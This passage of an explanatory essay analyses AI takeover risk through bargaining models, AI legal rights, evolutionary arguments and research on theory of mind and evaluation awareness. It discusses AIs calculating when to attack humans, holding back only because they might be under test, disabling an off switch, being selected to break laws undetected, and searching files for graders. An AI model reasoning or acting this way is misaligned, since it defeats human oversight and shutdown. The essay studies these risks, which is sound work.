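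Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider similar problems between AGIs. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls a conflict costly if there is an alternative that everyone involved would prefer. Agents that could reveal private information and make binding promises would avoid some such conflicts. But even very capable agents may not manage this, because adopting the necessary tools may be risky early in a competition between AGIs, and checking another agent's promises may require too much computation.

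Binding promises can even cause a war. In the first illustration, any share from 45 to 80 was acceptable to both sides. If the AI irrevocably committed to taking at least 70 and people to giving at most 50, they would fight even though each demand was reasonable on its own. Separately, agents that value another's suffering may not want to avoid the conflict at all.

Clifton and colleagues tentatively recommend research into how AIs acquire such spiteful preferences, because developers might be able to prevent them even in an AI that is misaligned in other ways. They also acknowledge that making AIs better at cooperating could help them collude against people. For example, an AI that can make a believable promise to a human government can also make one to another AI.

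### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies often coordinate on obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Many such limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. For example, an army may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

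An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by distinguishing civilian AIs from military ones. He also mentions publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. These ideas might prevent a war from escalating, but a territory would also give AIs a place to build their own industry, which would make them more likely to win.

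### Why a right to exist is not enough

Another way to encourage peace is to give both sides more to lose from war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this by giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. The proposal concerns moderately powerful AIs, which could threaten people but would still risk serious losses in a war.

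The law currently treats an AI as its owner's property. If a company's AI has goals that overlap 40% with its own, the company has reason to replace it when an AI with 80% overlap is available. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and the state would support the company. Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict with a matrix of invented payoffs, in which "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently and "ignore" means leaving it alone.

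| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

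One option is to give AIs only a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while letting their owners keep them at work. In Salib and Goldstein's version, AIs that obey get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, which would give them 1,000, and humans prefer using the AIs to ignoring them.

This peace can fail if the payoffs change. Suppose an unanswered attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The right must transfer more than 1,000 to the AIs to make them obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. But humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, and the AIs would then do best to attack, so no version of the right satisfies both sides.

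AIs would also find it hard to trust that humans would uphold the right, because whatever the AIs gain from it, humans lose. Humans would always have a reason to withdraw it, especially if they expected the AIs to become stronger. AIs that foresaw this would have the same incentives as in the original game.

### Contracts, property and the right to sue

A contract can make both parties better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time that it can use as it likes. Without enforcement, each side would do better by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. If a court can penalize whoever breaks the contract, both can risk trading. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate what it earned. It needs the right to sue for harm too, because otherwise people could threaten it instead of making offers.

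Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small trades to keep the peace between humans and AIs, since no court would survive to enforce a contract not to destroy each other. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. An attack would end the trading, so both sides have a continuing reason not to attack.

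Trade also helps when the two sides disagree about who would win. In the first illustration, people put the AI's chance at 0.2 and offered at most 40, while the AI demanded 45. If war would also destroy trade worth 10 to each side, people would offer up to 50 and the AI would accept 35, so a deal would be possible again.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. A survey of earlier research counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. These correlations might arise partly because peaceful neighbours find it easier to trade. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace, which is better evidence of cause and effect. But the experiment concerns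 voters' attitudes, and the people in all these studies could expect to need each other for a long time.

Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI might do better by lawful trade than by an easy conquest depends on legal changes of this kind, because an AI that can't own anything has no gains from lawful trade to lose. It is unclear whether those gains would be large and secure enough to restrain an AI that expected to become much stronger.

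### How secure the peace would be

Salib and Goldstein reach their figure of 1,667 trades by valuing gains in the distant future the same as gains today. They say that discounting later gains would generally mean only that cooperation needed more trades to become the better choice, but this is too optimistic. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end for good, each side can expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than a surprise attack is worth even if there is no limit on the number of trades. With these payoffs, cooperation beats a surprise attack only if the chance of a breakdown is below 0.06% per trade.

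A foreseeable end to trade would be worse still. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result holds only if trade has no fixed last round. If both sides expected the AI to stop needing people in about ten years, people would have reason to attack before then, as in the example of the power shift. Trade worth 10 a year to people in that example would raise the value of waiting from 100 to at most 150, which is still less than the 180 they would get by fighting at once. Trade would have to be worth at least 16 a year to them to prevent the war.

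Rights could also help an AI become stronger, since it might use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would have to report how it used its computing power, and it could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely and a full right to privacy, because privacy would make their strength harder to estimate. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, because the violation might do no immediate harm.

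These duties fit Goldstein's advice about information and power shifts, but people would have to be able to enforce them. An AI planning to break away would gain the most from secretly violating them. Salib and Goldstein suggest protections that wouldn't require people to win a war, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, so the system could deter an attack even if it couldn't stop one.

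They argue that rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than increase it, since without rights both sides would attack anyway. That conclusion depends on the original payoffs. They recognise that one could model relations between people and AIs differently, for example as a game in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. An AI with a small chance of winning and a tolerable alternative to takeover might also choose not to attack, even without new rights, and giving it money and legal independence could then create a new danger.

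Their advice to grant rights early also contains a tension. They say that early rights would be a convincing signal of good intentions, because people would be giving up something valuable while still in control. They also reply to those who fear that rights would be hard to take back, saying that people would unite to override those rights after a serious attack by AIs. But the easier it is for people to withdraw rights in an emergency, the less an AI can rely on them, since an AI that had done nothing wrong might lose everything because of another AI's crime.

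Even in Salib and Goldstein's model, AI rights don't guarantee peace. Once trade is possible, each side does best to cooperate if it expects cooperation, but to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help both sides expect cooperation. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that rights would remove the motive for war.

### When people have little left to sell

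Trade can protect people only while they have something that an AI wants to buy. People could sell an AI their land and materials only once. For lasting protection, Salib and Goldstein rely on human labour and the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why an employer may hire a worker even if the employer is better at every task.

In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her, even though Alice is faster. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, even if its own robots could do the work better, because controlling the robots would take computing time away from finding primes.

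The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of advanced chips, people make good employees because they don't need those chips to live. But keeping people alive takes energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a more capable AI might solve the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, so greater capability doesn't always make people less useful to it.

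A more basic objection is that comparative advantage explains why trade can be better than doing all the work oneself, but a powerful AI could also take what people have. Suppose a technician's work frees computing time worth 5 to an AI, and the land that feeds the technician would be worth 8 to it as a solar farm. If the AI respects the technician's ownership of the land, it can pay a wage below 5 and both can gain. If it can take the land and lose nothing except the technician's work, it gains 8 and loses 5.

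Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. The AI's best offer to a technician who owned nothing might be less than the price of food, because AIs would be bidding for the land needed to grow it. The AI could also design simple machines to do the technician's work without using advanced chips. Human labour would then compete with those machines, and the value of the AI's time would no longer affect the technician's wage.

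Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't expect trade to protect people from a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein agree about the extreme case, where an AI is strong enough to face no real risk from people and gain nothing from them. "We are dead either way," they write. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares, however, about how soon an AI would reach that point, and think it could be far more capable than people and still profit from trade. That is possible if chips remain the main shortage and war remains expensive, but the principle of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee either condition.

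The answer to Fox and Shulman's 2010 question about an AI too strong for others to threaten then depends on the AI's values. If sparing people would take at most a billionth of its resources, as the commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed, the AI might spare them even if it cared about them only slightly.

But an AI with no concern for people would not give up even a billionth of its resources for them. One with slight concern might satisfy it with even less, perhaps by keeping detailed records of humanity or holding a few people captive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals, and they doubt that a world of free and healthy people would best serve those goals.

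At first, while the AI had only Earth, it would also have to give up more to spare people, because keeping the planet liveable would delay its expansion. The defenders of slight concern have a good argument that sparing people would require the AI to give up little in the long term. They still need a reason to think that the AI would accept the delay, and that it would care about people living the lives they themselves want.

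### An agent that may be under test

An AI that believes it could take over might still hesitate if it can't tell whether the opportunity is real. People could be testing it, or running it in a simulated world, to see whether it tries. If they shut down every AI that fails and release those that pass, an AI has reason to behave well in case it is being tested.

Suppose an AI agent can't tell whether an opportunity to take over is real or a test. A real attempt would succeed 90% of the time, and success is worth 1, while a failed attempt or being shut down for failing a test is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.7 from behaving well, it should hold back when it thinks the chance of a test is above about 22%. If it expects only 0.1, it should hold back only when that chance is above about 89%. Uncertainty about tests therefore deters an agent much more effectively when it expects a good outcome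 from behaving well.

The argument fails if the agent gains nothing by behaving well in the simulation. If the simulation will end the same way whatever the agent does, its choice matters only if the world is real, so it should act as though it is. The agent also has less reason for restraint as it gets better at recognising tests. An AI that can check its surroundings in thousands of independent ways may eventually be almost certain that an opportunity is real, and developers would have trouble building a test that convincing.

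## What evolution and human history suggest

Bargaining theory takes each side's goals as given. People often guess at an AI's goals from cases they know, such as humans wiping out the dodo or European empires subjugating much of the Americas. Several scientists think these cases are misleading because natural selection shaped the motives of the humans involved, but not an AI's.

### An urge that came from evolution

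The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a contest for mates and scarce resources that gave people a desire to beat rivals as well as an ability to reason. Pinker thinks that people who fear a robot uprising project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he compared their fear to worrying that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles.

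The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans are also very intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance is more closely correlated with testosterone than with intelligence.

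The elephants are a useful comparison because males and females presumably differ little in intelligence. The comparison suggests that a highly intelligent animal need not enjoy being in charge, though a few species can't establish a general rule. It also doesn't show what an agent with no desire to be in charge would do if control helped it get something else.

Russell quoted Pinker and LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) and replied that instrumental convergence would lead a machine to seek survival and resources even if its developers built in no desire for either. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made much the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026).

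Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would intervene 1% of the time, the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time by leaving the human alone and 100% of the time by pressing the button. It therefore presses the button, even though it has no emotions or survival instinct.

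In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brought a 2% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, its chance of getting the coffee would fall to 0.98, and it would do better to leave the human alone. He added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

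LeCun thought developers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective, and incompetent to build a machine whose objective they couldn't correct. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once problems appeared. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, because the company had initially given a very powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since developers do choose bad objectives and can fix them when the system can't resist the change.

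LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals must be much weaker than built-in drives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But an orangutan gains little from controlling other orangutans, because it can't easily make them gather fruit for it. An AI that controlled a data centre could use every processor in it.

In a 2020 debate with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker disputed the claim that an AI would try to survive in order to achieve its goals. He argued that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is weak evidence because it doesn't plan. The bee shows that survival need not be a final goal, but Russell had never claimed that it was. An agent that values survival only as a means would also sacrifice itself when that served its goal better.

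Russell said in the same debate that he knew of no serious thinker on these risks who blamed a "will to dominance". He also didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, since early warnings would probably lead people to make it safe or restrict it. He claimed that developers can't list everything people care about. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine changed it.

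The evolutionary argument therefore weakens the case for expecting an AI to want domination for its own sake, but it doesn't address the argument that an AI might seek domination as a means to other goals. Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis, which he regards as a fancy name for David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. He infers from it that an AI need not want power, while Bostrom used it to argue that an AI need not care about people.

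### Intelligence that grew out of social life

Another evolutionary argument, the social intelligence hypothesis, begins with cooperation. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates became intelligent largely because group life is demanding. A monkey that can remember who helped it, predict a rival's next move and notice a cheat will do better than one that can't. As some group members get better at this, group life gets harder for the rest, so intelligence keeps rising.

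Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, gives a related account of human intelligence as an adaptation to a life that depends on knowledge and other people. Our ancestors used reasoning to overcome the defences of plants and animals, for instance by making weapons and traps. Those defences evolve slowly, but people can invent a new trap in an afternoon and teach their neighbours to make it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who wrote *What Is Intelligence?*, draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. He regards dominance and hierarchy as an old and often regrettable part of human heritage, but thinks the larger story is cooperation, in which simple entities combine into more capable ones. The Digital Speaker's *Embracing AI* summarises his view that AI is an extension of humanity and that our greatest achievements come from cooperation. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*,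 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, raises a related concern that attention to distant extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now.

Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. The partnership made complex life possible, but the mitochondria lost most of their genes and can no longer live on their own. People could form a similarly productive partnership with AIs and still end up unable to leave it or change its terms.

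Even if intelligence arose from social life, an intelligent agent won't necessarily have cooperative motives. The social intelligence hypothesis accounts for social awareness, which is as useful for deceiving an ally as for keeping one. In Pinker's account, people cooperated closely, but sometimes they did so to trap other animals, so a species can be generous within its group while being ruthless to those outside it.

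Human sympathy also developed among individuals who needed each other for a long time. An AI could learn a great deal about people from their writing without ever depending on a friend.

### When stronger species leave weaker ones alone

Brennan-Marquez uses bees to show that a stronger party may protect a weaker one. He argues more broadly that relations between powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference, and that eradication and subjugation are rare.

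In mutualism, both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, who would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and that the wolves keep other predators away. Agents avoid each other when a fight isn't worth the trouble. People and jellyfish can harm each other, but a diver who meets a jellyfish usually swims away, and nobody has tried to exterminate jellyfish. Criminal gangs similarly tend to look for new markets instead of fighting rivals to the end. Indifference, like that of most people toward plankton, is the most common relation.

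Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI might become far more capable than people, but he doesn't think this would make catastrophe more likely. The abilities that made it easier to eradicate people would also make it easier to avoid or cooperate with them. He adds that language removes an old barrier to cooperation. People might hire ants to work in narrow spaces if they could explain the job and agree on a price.

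His argument about capability works when the stronger side only wants to be rid of a threat, but fails when it also wants the weaker side's habitat. Suppose eradicating a species takes 50 units of effort, avoiding it takes 10, and its habitat is worth 8 units to the stronger side. Eradication yields 8 − 50 = −42, so avoidance is better at −10. Now suppose technology cuts the effort for both options to a tenth. Eradication yields 8 − 5 = 3 and avoidance yields −1, so eradication is now better. The habitat's value hasn't changed, but the difference in effort between the two options has fallen from 40 to 4, which is less than the habitat is worth.

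The wolves and geladas are also poor evidence about an agent with many more options. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone because the adults' company is worth more to them than an easy meal. A wolf that could find every rodent itself and didn't fear the adults would have much less reason for restraint. People don't compete with jellyfish for a place to live, and most plankton is nowhere near anything people want to build.

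Human indifference has been deadly to species whose habitat people wanted. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have harmed many rainforest species without meaning to, and that an AI determined to turn Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation. He treats such cases as a small share of all relations between species. But for an AI that needs land, energy and materials, the relevant comparison is with cases in which a much stronger species wanted what a weaker one was using, not with all relations between species. A count of present-day relations also omits many of the worst outcomes, because it excludes extinct species.

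He also defines peaceful outcomes broadly enough to include an AI that "farms" people for their usefulness. He thinks people might even flourish this way, as domestication spared Bengal cats the work of finding food. But a cat's owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, so an AI that kept people this way would still dominate them.

### Competition among AIs

Zador and LeCun assume that AIs are not subject to natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* treats that assumption as open to question, and in 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it is false. He thinks competition between companies and between armies will put AIs through a selection process of their own.

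Hendrycks begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ from each other, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AIs will differ because a bank and an army want different things from them. New models will resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code. The models that customers like will spread, and competitors will imitate them.

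He next considers which traits spread. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes earn more. Other firms copy it or lose business to it. An AI that only appears useful may also spread, and so may one that a firm relies on so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. Meanwhile, people check the AIs less often because checking is slow and months have passed without a mistake.

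Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others. Such behaviour needs no malice. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and an AI that replaces a worker may also count as selfish in this sense. His argument concludes that these AIs would become more capable than people and have little reason to look after us, so people could lose control of their own future.

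He supports the argument with the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of successors it has, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures whether individuals with more of the trait have more successors. The second measures how much successors differ from the individuals they came from.

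Suppose half of all AI agents are willing to break the law when it pays, and each of them has 10% more successors than a law-abiding agent. If copying is exact, the lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation. At the same rate, lawbreakers that started as 1% of all agents would make up about half after 48 generations, and AI generations can be short.

But developers can intervene through the second term. If they found and removed the trait in more than about 9% of the successors that inherited it, the trait would die out despite its advantage. The first term could also change, for example if customers stopped buying agents that broke the law. Selection favours whatever gets an agent copied, so companies that want obedient AIs could select for obedience, as farmers have bred cattle for docility.

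Ben Garfinkel raised another doubt in his review of Carlsmith's report, which Brennan-Marquez cites. AI training often involves little or no competition for resources, so it may not encourage aggression the way natural environments do. The logistics agent may never have had to take electricity from another AI to keep running, even though firms compete to sell it.

Hendrycks argues that competition has already weakened the control developers would need to breed safe AIs. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, while later systems taught themselves in ways that even their developers struggle to explain. This is evidence that companies will give up transparency for better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish. The loss of transparency still weakens developers' control, because they can't remove a trait they can't detect.

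Natural selection has made some animals altruistic. Vampire bats share blood with hungry members of their group, and ants work for a colony without having offspring. Hendrycks argues that the main causes of such behaviour would do little to make AIs help people. Returning favours, like trading, would benefit an AI only while people had something to offer it. Animals also evolve to help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs.

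Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions in which cooperators band together against exploiters. His argument is most convincing for AIs that copy and modify themselves without supervision, because human preferences would then have little effect on which ones spread. While people still choose which AIs to run, the argument is better read as a warning about what they might reward by mistake.

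### A conquest and a settlement

Pinker lists the conquistadors among the comparisons he thinks people wrongly apply to AI. The conquest of Mexico is still relevant because it began with a small force that had a sudden advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in a region where nobody had seen horses, steel swords or guns. Moctezuma, the Aztec ruler, sent him gifts of gold, which showed the Spaniards how much they stood to gain. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521.

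The Spaniards needed more than better weapons to defeat the Aztecs. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside them, and smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population before the final siege. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to want the Aztecs beaten, and Spain later granted them some privileges, but they too came under Spanish rule. An AI with a similar advantage might also do better by joining one human faction against another than by fighting everyone at once.

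The republic of Ragusa, a small trading port that is now the Croatian city of Dubrovnik, had a very different experience with its stronger neighbour, the Ottoman Empire, which conquered most of the surrounding Balkans. From the fifteenth century, Ragusa paid the sultan a yearly tribute, eventually 12,500 gold ducats. In return it kept its own government and laws, and its merchants could trade throughout the empire. The arrangement lasted about 350 years.

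Ragusa couldn't have defeated the Ottomans, but it was worth more to them as a neutral port than as a conquered town. It gave them a trade route to Italy even when they were at war with Christian states, and those states might have helped it if the sultan had attacked. Both sides could expect this to remain true for a long time, which is the condition for a stable deal in the bargaining model. Napoleon's troops occupied the city in 1806, and France abolished the republic in 1808. Ragusa's deal with the Ottomans didn't protect it from another great power, and a deal with one AI might similarly not protect people from the next.

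Two cases can't show how often strong powers conquer weak ones. We also can't tell from them whether Pinker or Russell is right about motives, because the Spaniards wanted glory and rank as well as gold, land and labour. An AI would have no evolved reason to seek glory, but it might still want the modern equivalents of land and labour. People would be safer if, like Ragusa, they were useful, hard to replace and able to call on others for help.

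### What current models learn from

A language model first learns to predict human writing, and developers then train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. It has never had to find food or a mate, so Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that it has no evolved need to win fights. But Pinker's contrast between evolved and designed minds doesn't quite fit language models, because developers don't write a model's motives into it line by line.

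The people who wrote a language model's training text did evolve. They described revenge, ambition, kindness and fair dealing, and a model can learn to imitate all of these. Some of them also wrote about machines that fear death. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, recalls that the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* begs an astronaut not to disconnect it, and allows that the computer may only be performing a desire to live. A language model could produce the same plea because its training text contained many similar ones. The plea would then be weak evidence of a drive to survive, but a model that acted on it could be dangerous whether or not it had such a drive.

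Rewards for completing tasks can create a different problem, closer to the one Russell describes. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward, including behaviour the developers didn't notice. Experiments can measure how much this affects a model's motives. If the logistics agent had scored better in training by quietly using another department's servers, it might keep doing so once deployed, even though it has no ancestors that had to fight for territory.

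## Tests of how well AI models understand other minds

A language model can predict the next line of a story more easily if it keeps track of what each character believes. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and have long tested children for it. Researchers now give language models the same tests, as well as newer tests of whether models recognise their own situation and can change people's minds.

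### From false beliefs to faux pas

A false-belief test checks whether someone can distinguish what is true from what another person thinks is true. In one version, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The test-taker knows what is in the bag and has to say what the woman thinks is in it. In another common version, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it. Children develop this ability between about four and six years old.

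Now suppose the owner secretly watches through a window as another person moves the object. She will look for it in the new place, but the person who moved it expects her to look in the old one. Asking where that person expects her to look tests second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief. People can follow longer chains, such as "I think that you believe that she knows". A forum thread, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reproduces the abstract of a paper on such chains by Winnie Street and colleagues. According to the paper's title, language models perform as well as human adults.

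In *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Kosinski (2024) gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, which were new so that the models could not rely on tests they had already read. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote them. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would therefore fail.

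Older models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight of its scenarios right. If a model answered each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only 43% of the tasks.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared three models with adults on a wider set of tests. The project, including follow-up experiments, involved 1,907 people.

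| Test | What it requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predicting where someone will look for a moved object | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Telling ironic remarks from sincere ones | Better than people | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting | Understanding an indirect request | Better than people | About the same | Worse |
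| Strange stories | Explaining misleading or non-literal remarks | Better than people | About the same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Seeing that a speaker gave offence unknowingly | Worse than people | Worse | Better |

In one of the faux pas stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked which was more likely, GPT-4 got every answer right, so it had made the inference but had not stated it. LLaMA2-70B's high score was misleading because the model tended to answer that speakers didn't know, which was correct in every original story.

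### Small changes and harder stories

Critics suspected that models had learned the pattern of these tests without understanding them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the test in which Ullman made the bag of popcorn transparent. The woman can see the popcorn, so she should not believe the label, but GPT-3.5 often answered as though she did.

Strachan and colleagues found similar failures in GPT models, but they also gave the altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. A person might miss the word "transparent" or stick to a familiar script. The models' failures show that their understanding was fragile, but not that they had none, since people understand other minds and also failed.

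Sclar and colleagues made the test harder more systematically with ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a model is likely to get wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories. Training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Models can therefore learn to track more complicated beliefs, though some of the gain may come from getting used to the stories' style.

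Later tests cover more than false beliefs. In one, models play characters and state their thoughts before each line of dialogue, so researchers can compare what the characters know, want and feel with what others think they know, want and feel. Even strong models did worse than people on this test, particularly on false beliefs. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 questions of 46 types. Performance varied greatly by question type.

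CogToM appeared in January 2026, so its results are weak evidence about models released since. But the uneven results are a reason to distrust any single score such as "the level of a six-year-old". A six-year-old who understands false beliefs can usually also tell when a parent is annoyed, but a model's strengths need not come in the same combinations.

### Recognising a test

A model's social awareness includes situational awareness, which means knowing that it is an AI and what setting it is in. A model with evaluation awareness can tell a test from real use.

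Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model records of conversations and asking which came from tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether anyone would suffer if the answer were subtly wrong. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation about 89% of the time. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families.

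These scores depend partly on the test materials. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task. The best questions also differed between models, and using a fixed set of questions lowered some scores by as much as 0.08.

Spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about tests unprompted. To measure unprompted thinking, researchers read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure this in an experimental model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 2% early in a training run to 20.6% late in the run. The model sometimes searched its files for the program that would grade it.

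Hobbhahn, of Apollo, thinks this rise came from training on capabilities. In a separate, short training run meant to reduce scheming, his team removed every example that mentioned being tested, and the rate still went up. So developers can't assume that evaluation awareness comes only from carelessly chosen training examples.

Later figures are mostly higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. But the rise may not have been steady. Forkast, a news outlet, reports that Apollo found rates of 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 figures suggests that rates from different rounds of testing are hard to compare.

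These rates also vary with the kind of task. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks in a simulation, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, where several models were doing real work, so models occasionally suspect a test when there is none. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports much lower rates for six models whose weights anyone can download. At least 93.9% of their answers to honesty-test questions contained no hint of awareness, and the models stated it outright or adapted to it in at most 0.2%.

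Such counts can miss awareness that a model doesn't write down. Li and colleagues cite research that detected evaluation awareness in the internal activity of a Llama model. OpenAI found that Astra could do more without written reasoning than earlier models, which makes its written reasoning a less complete record.

Models can recognise a test and still be wrong about their own situation. Hobbhahn describes an evaluation in which testers tried to tell o4-mini, an OpenAI model, about its successor. The model wouldn't accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario to fit its false beliefs. Other models became confused about the date.

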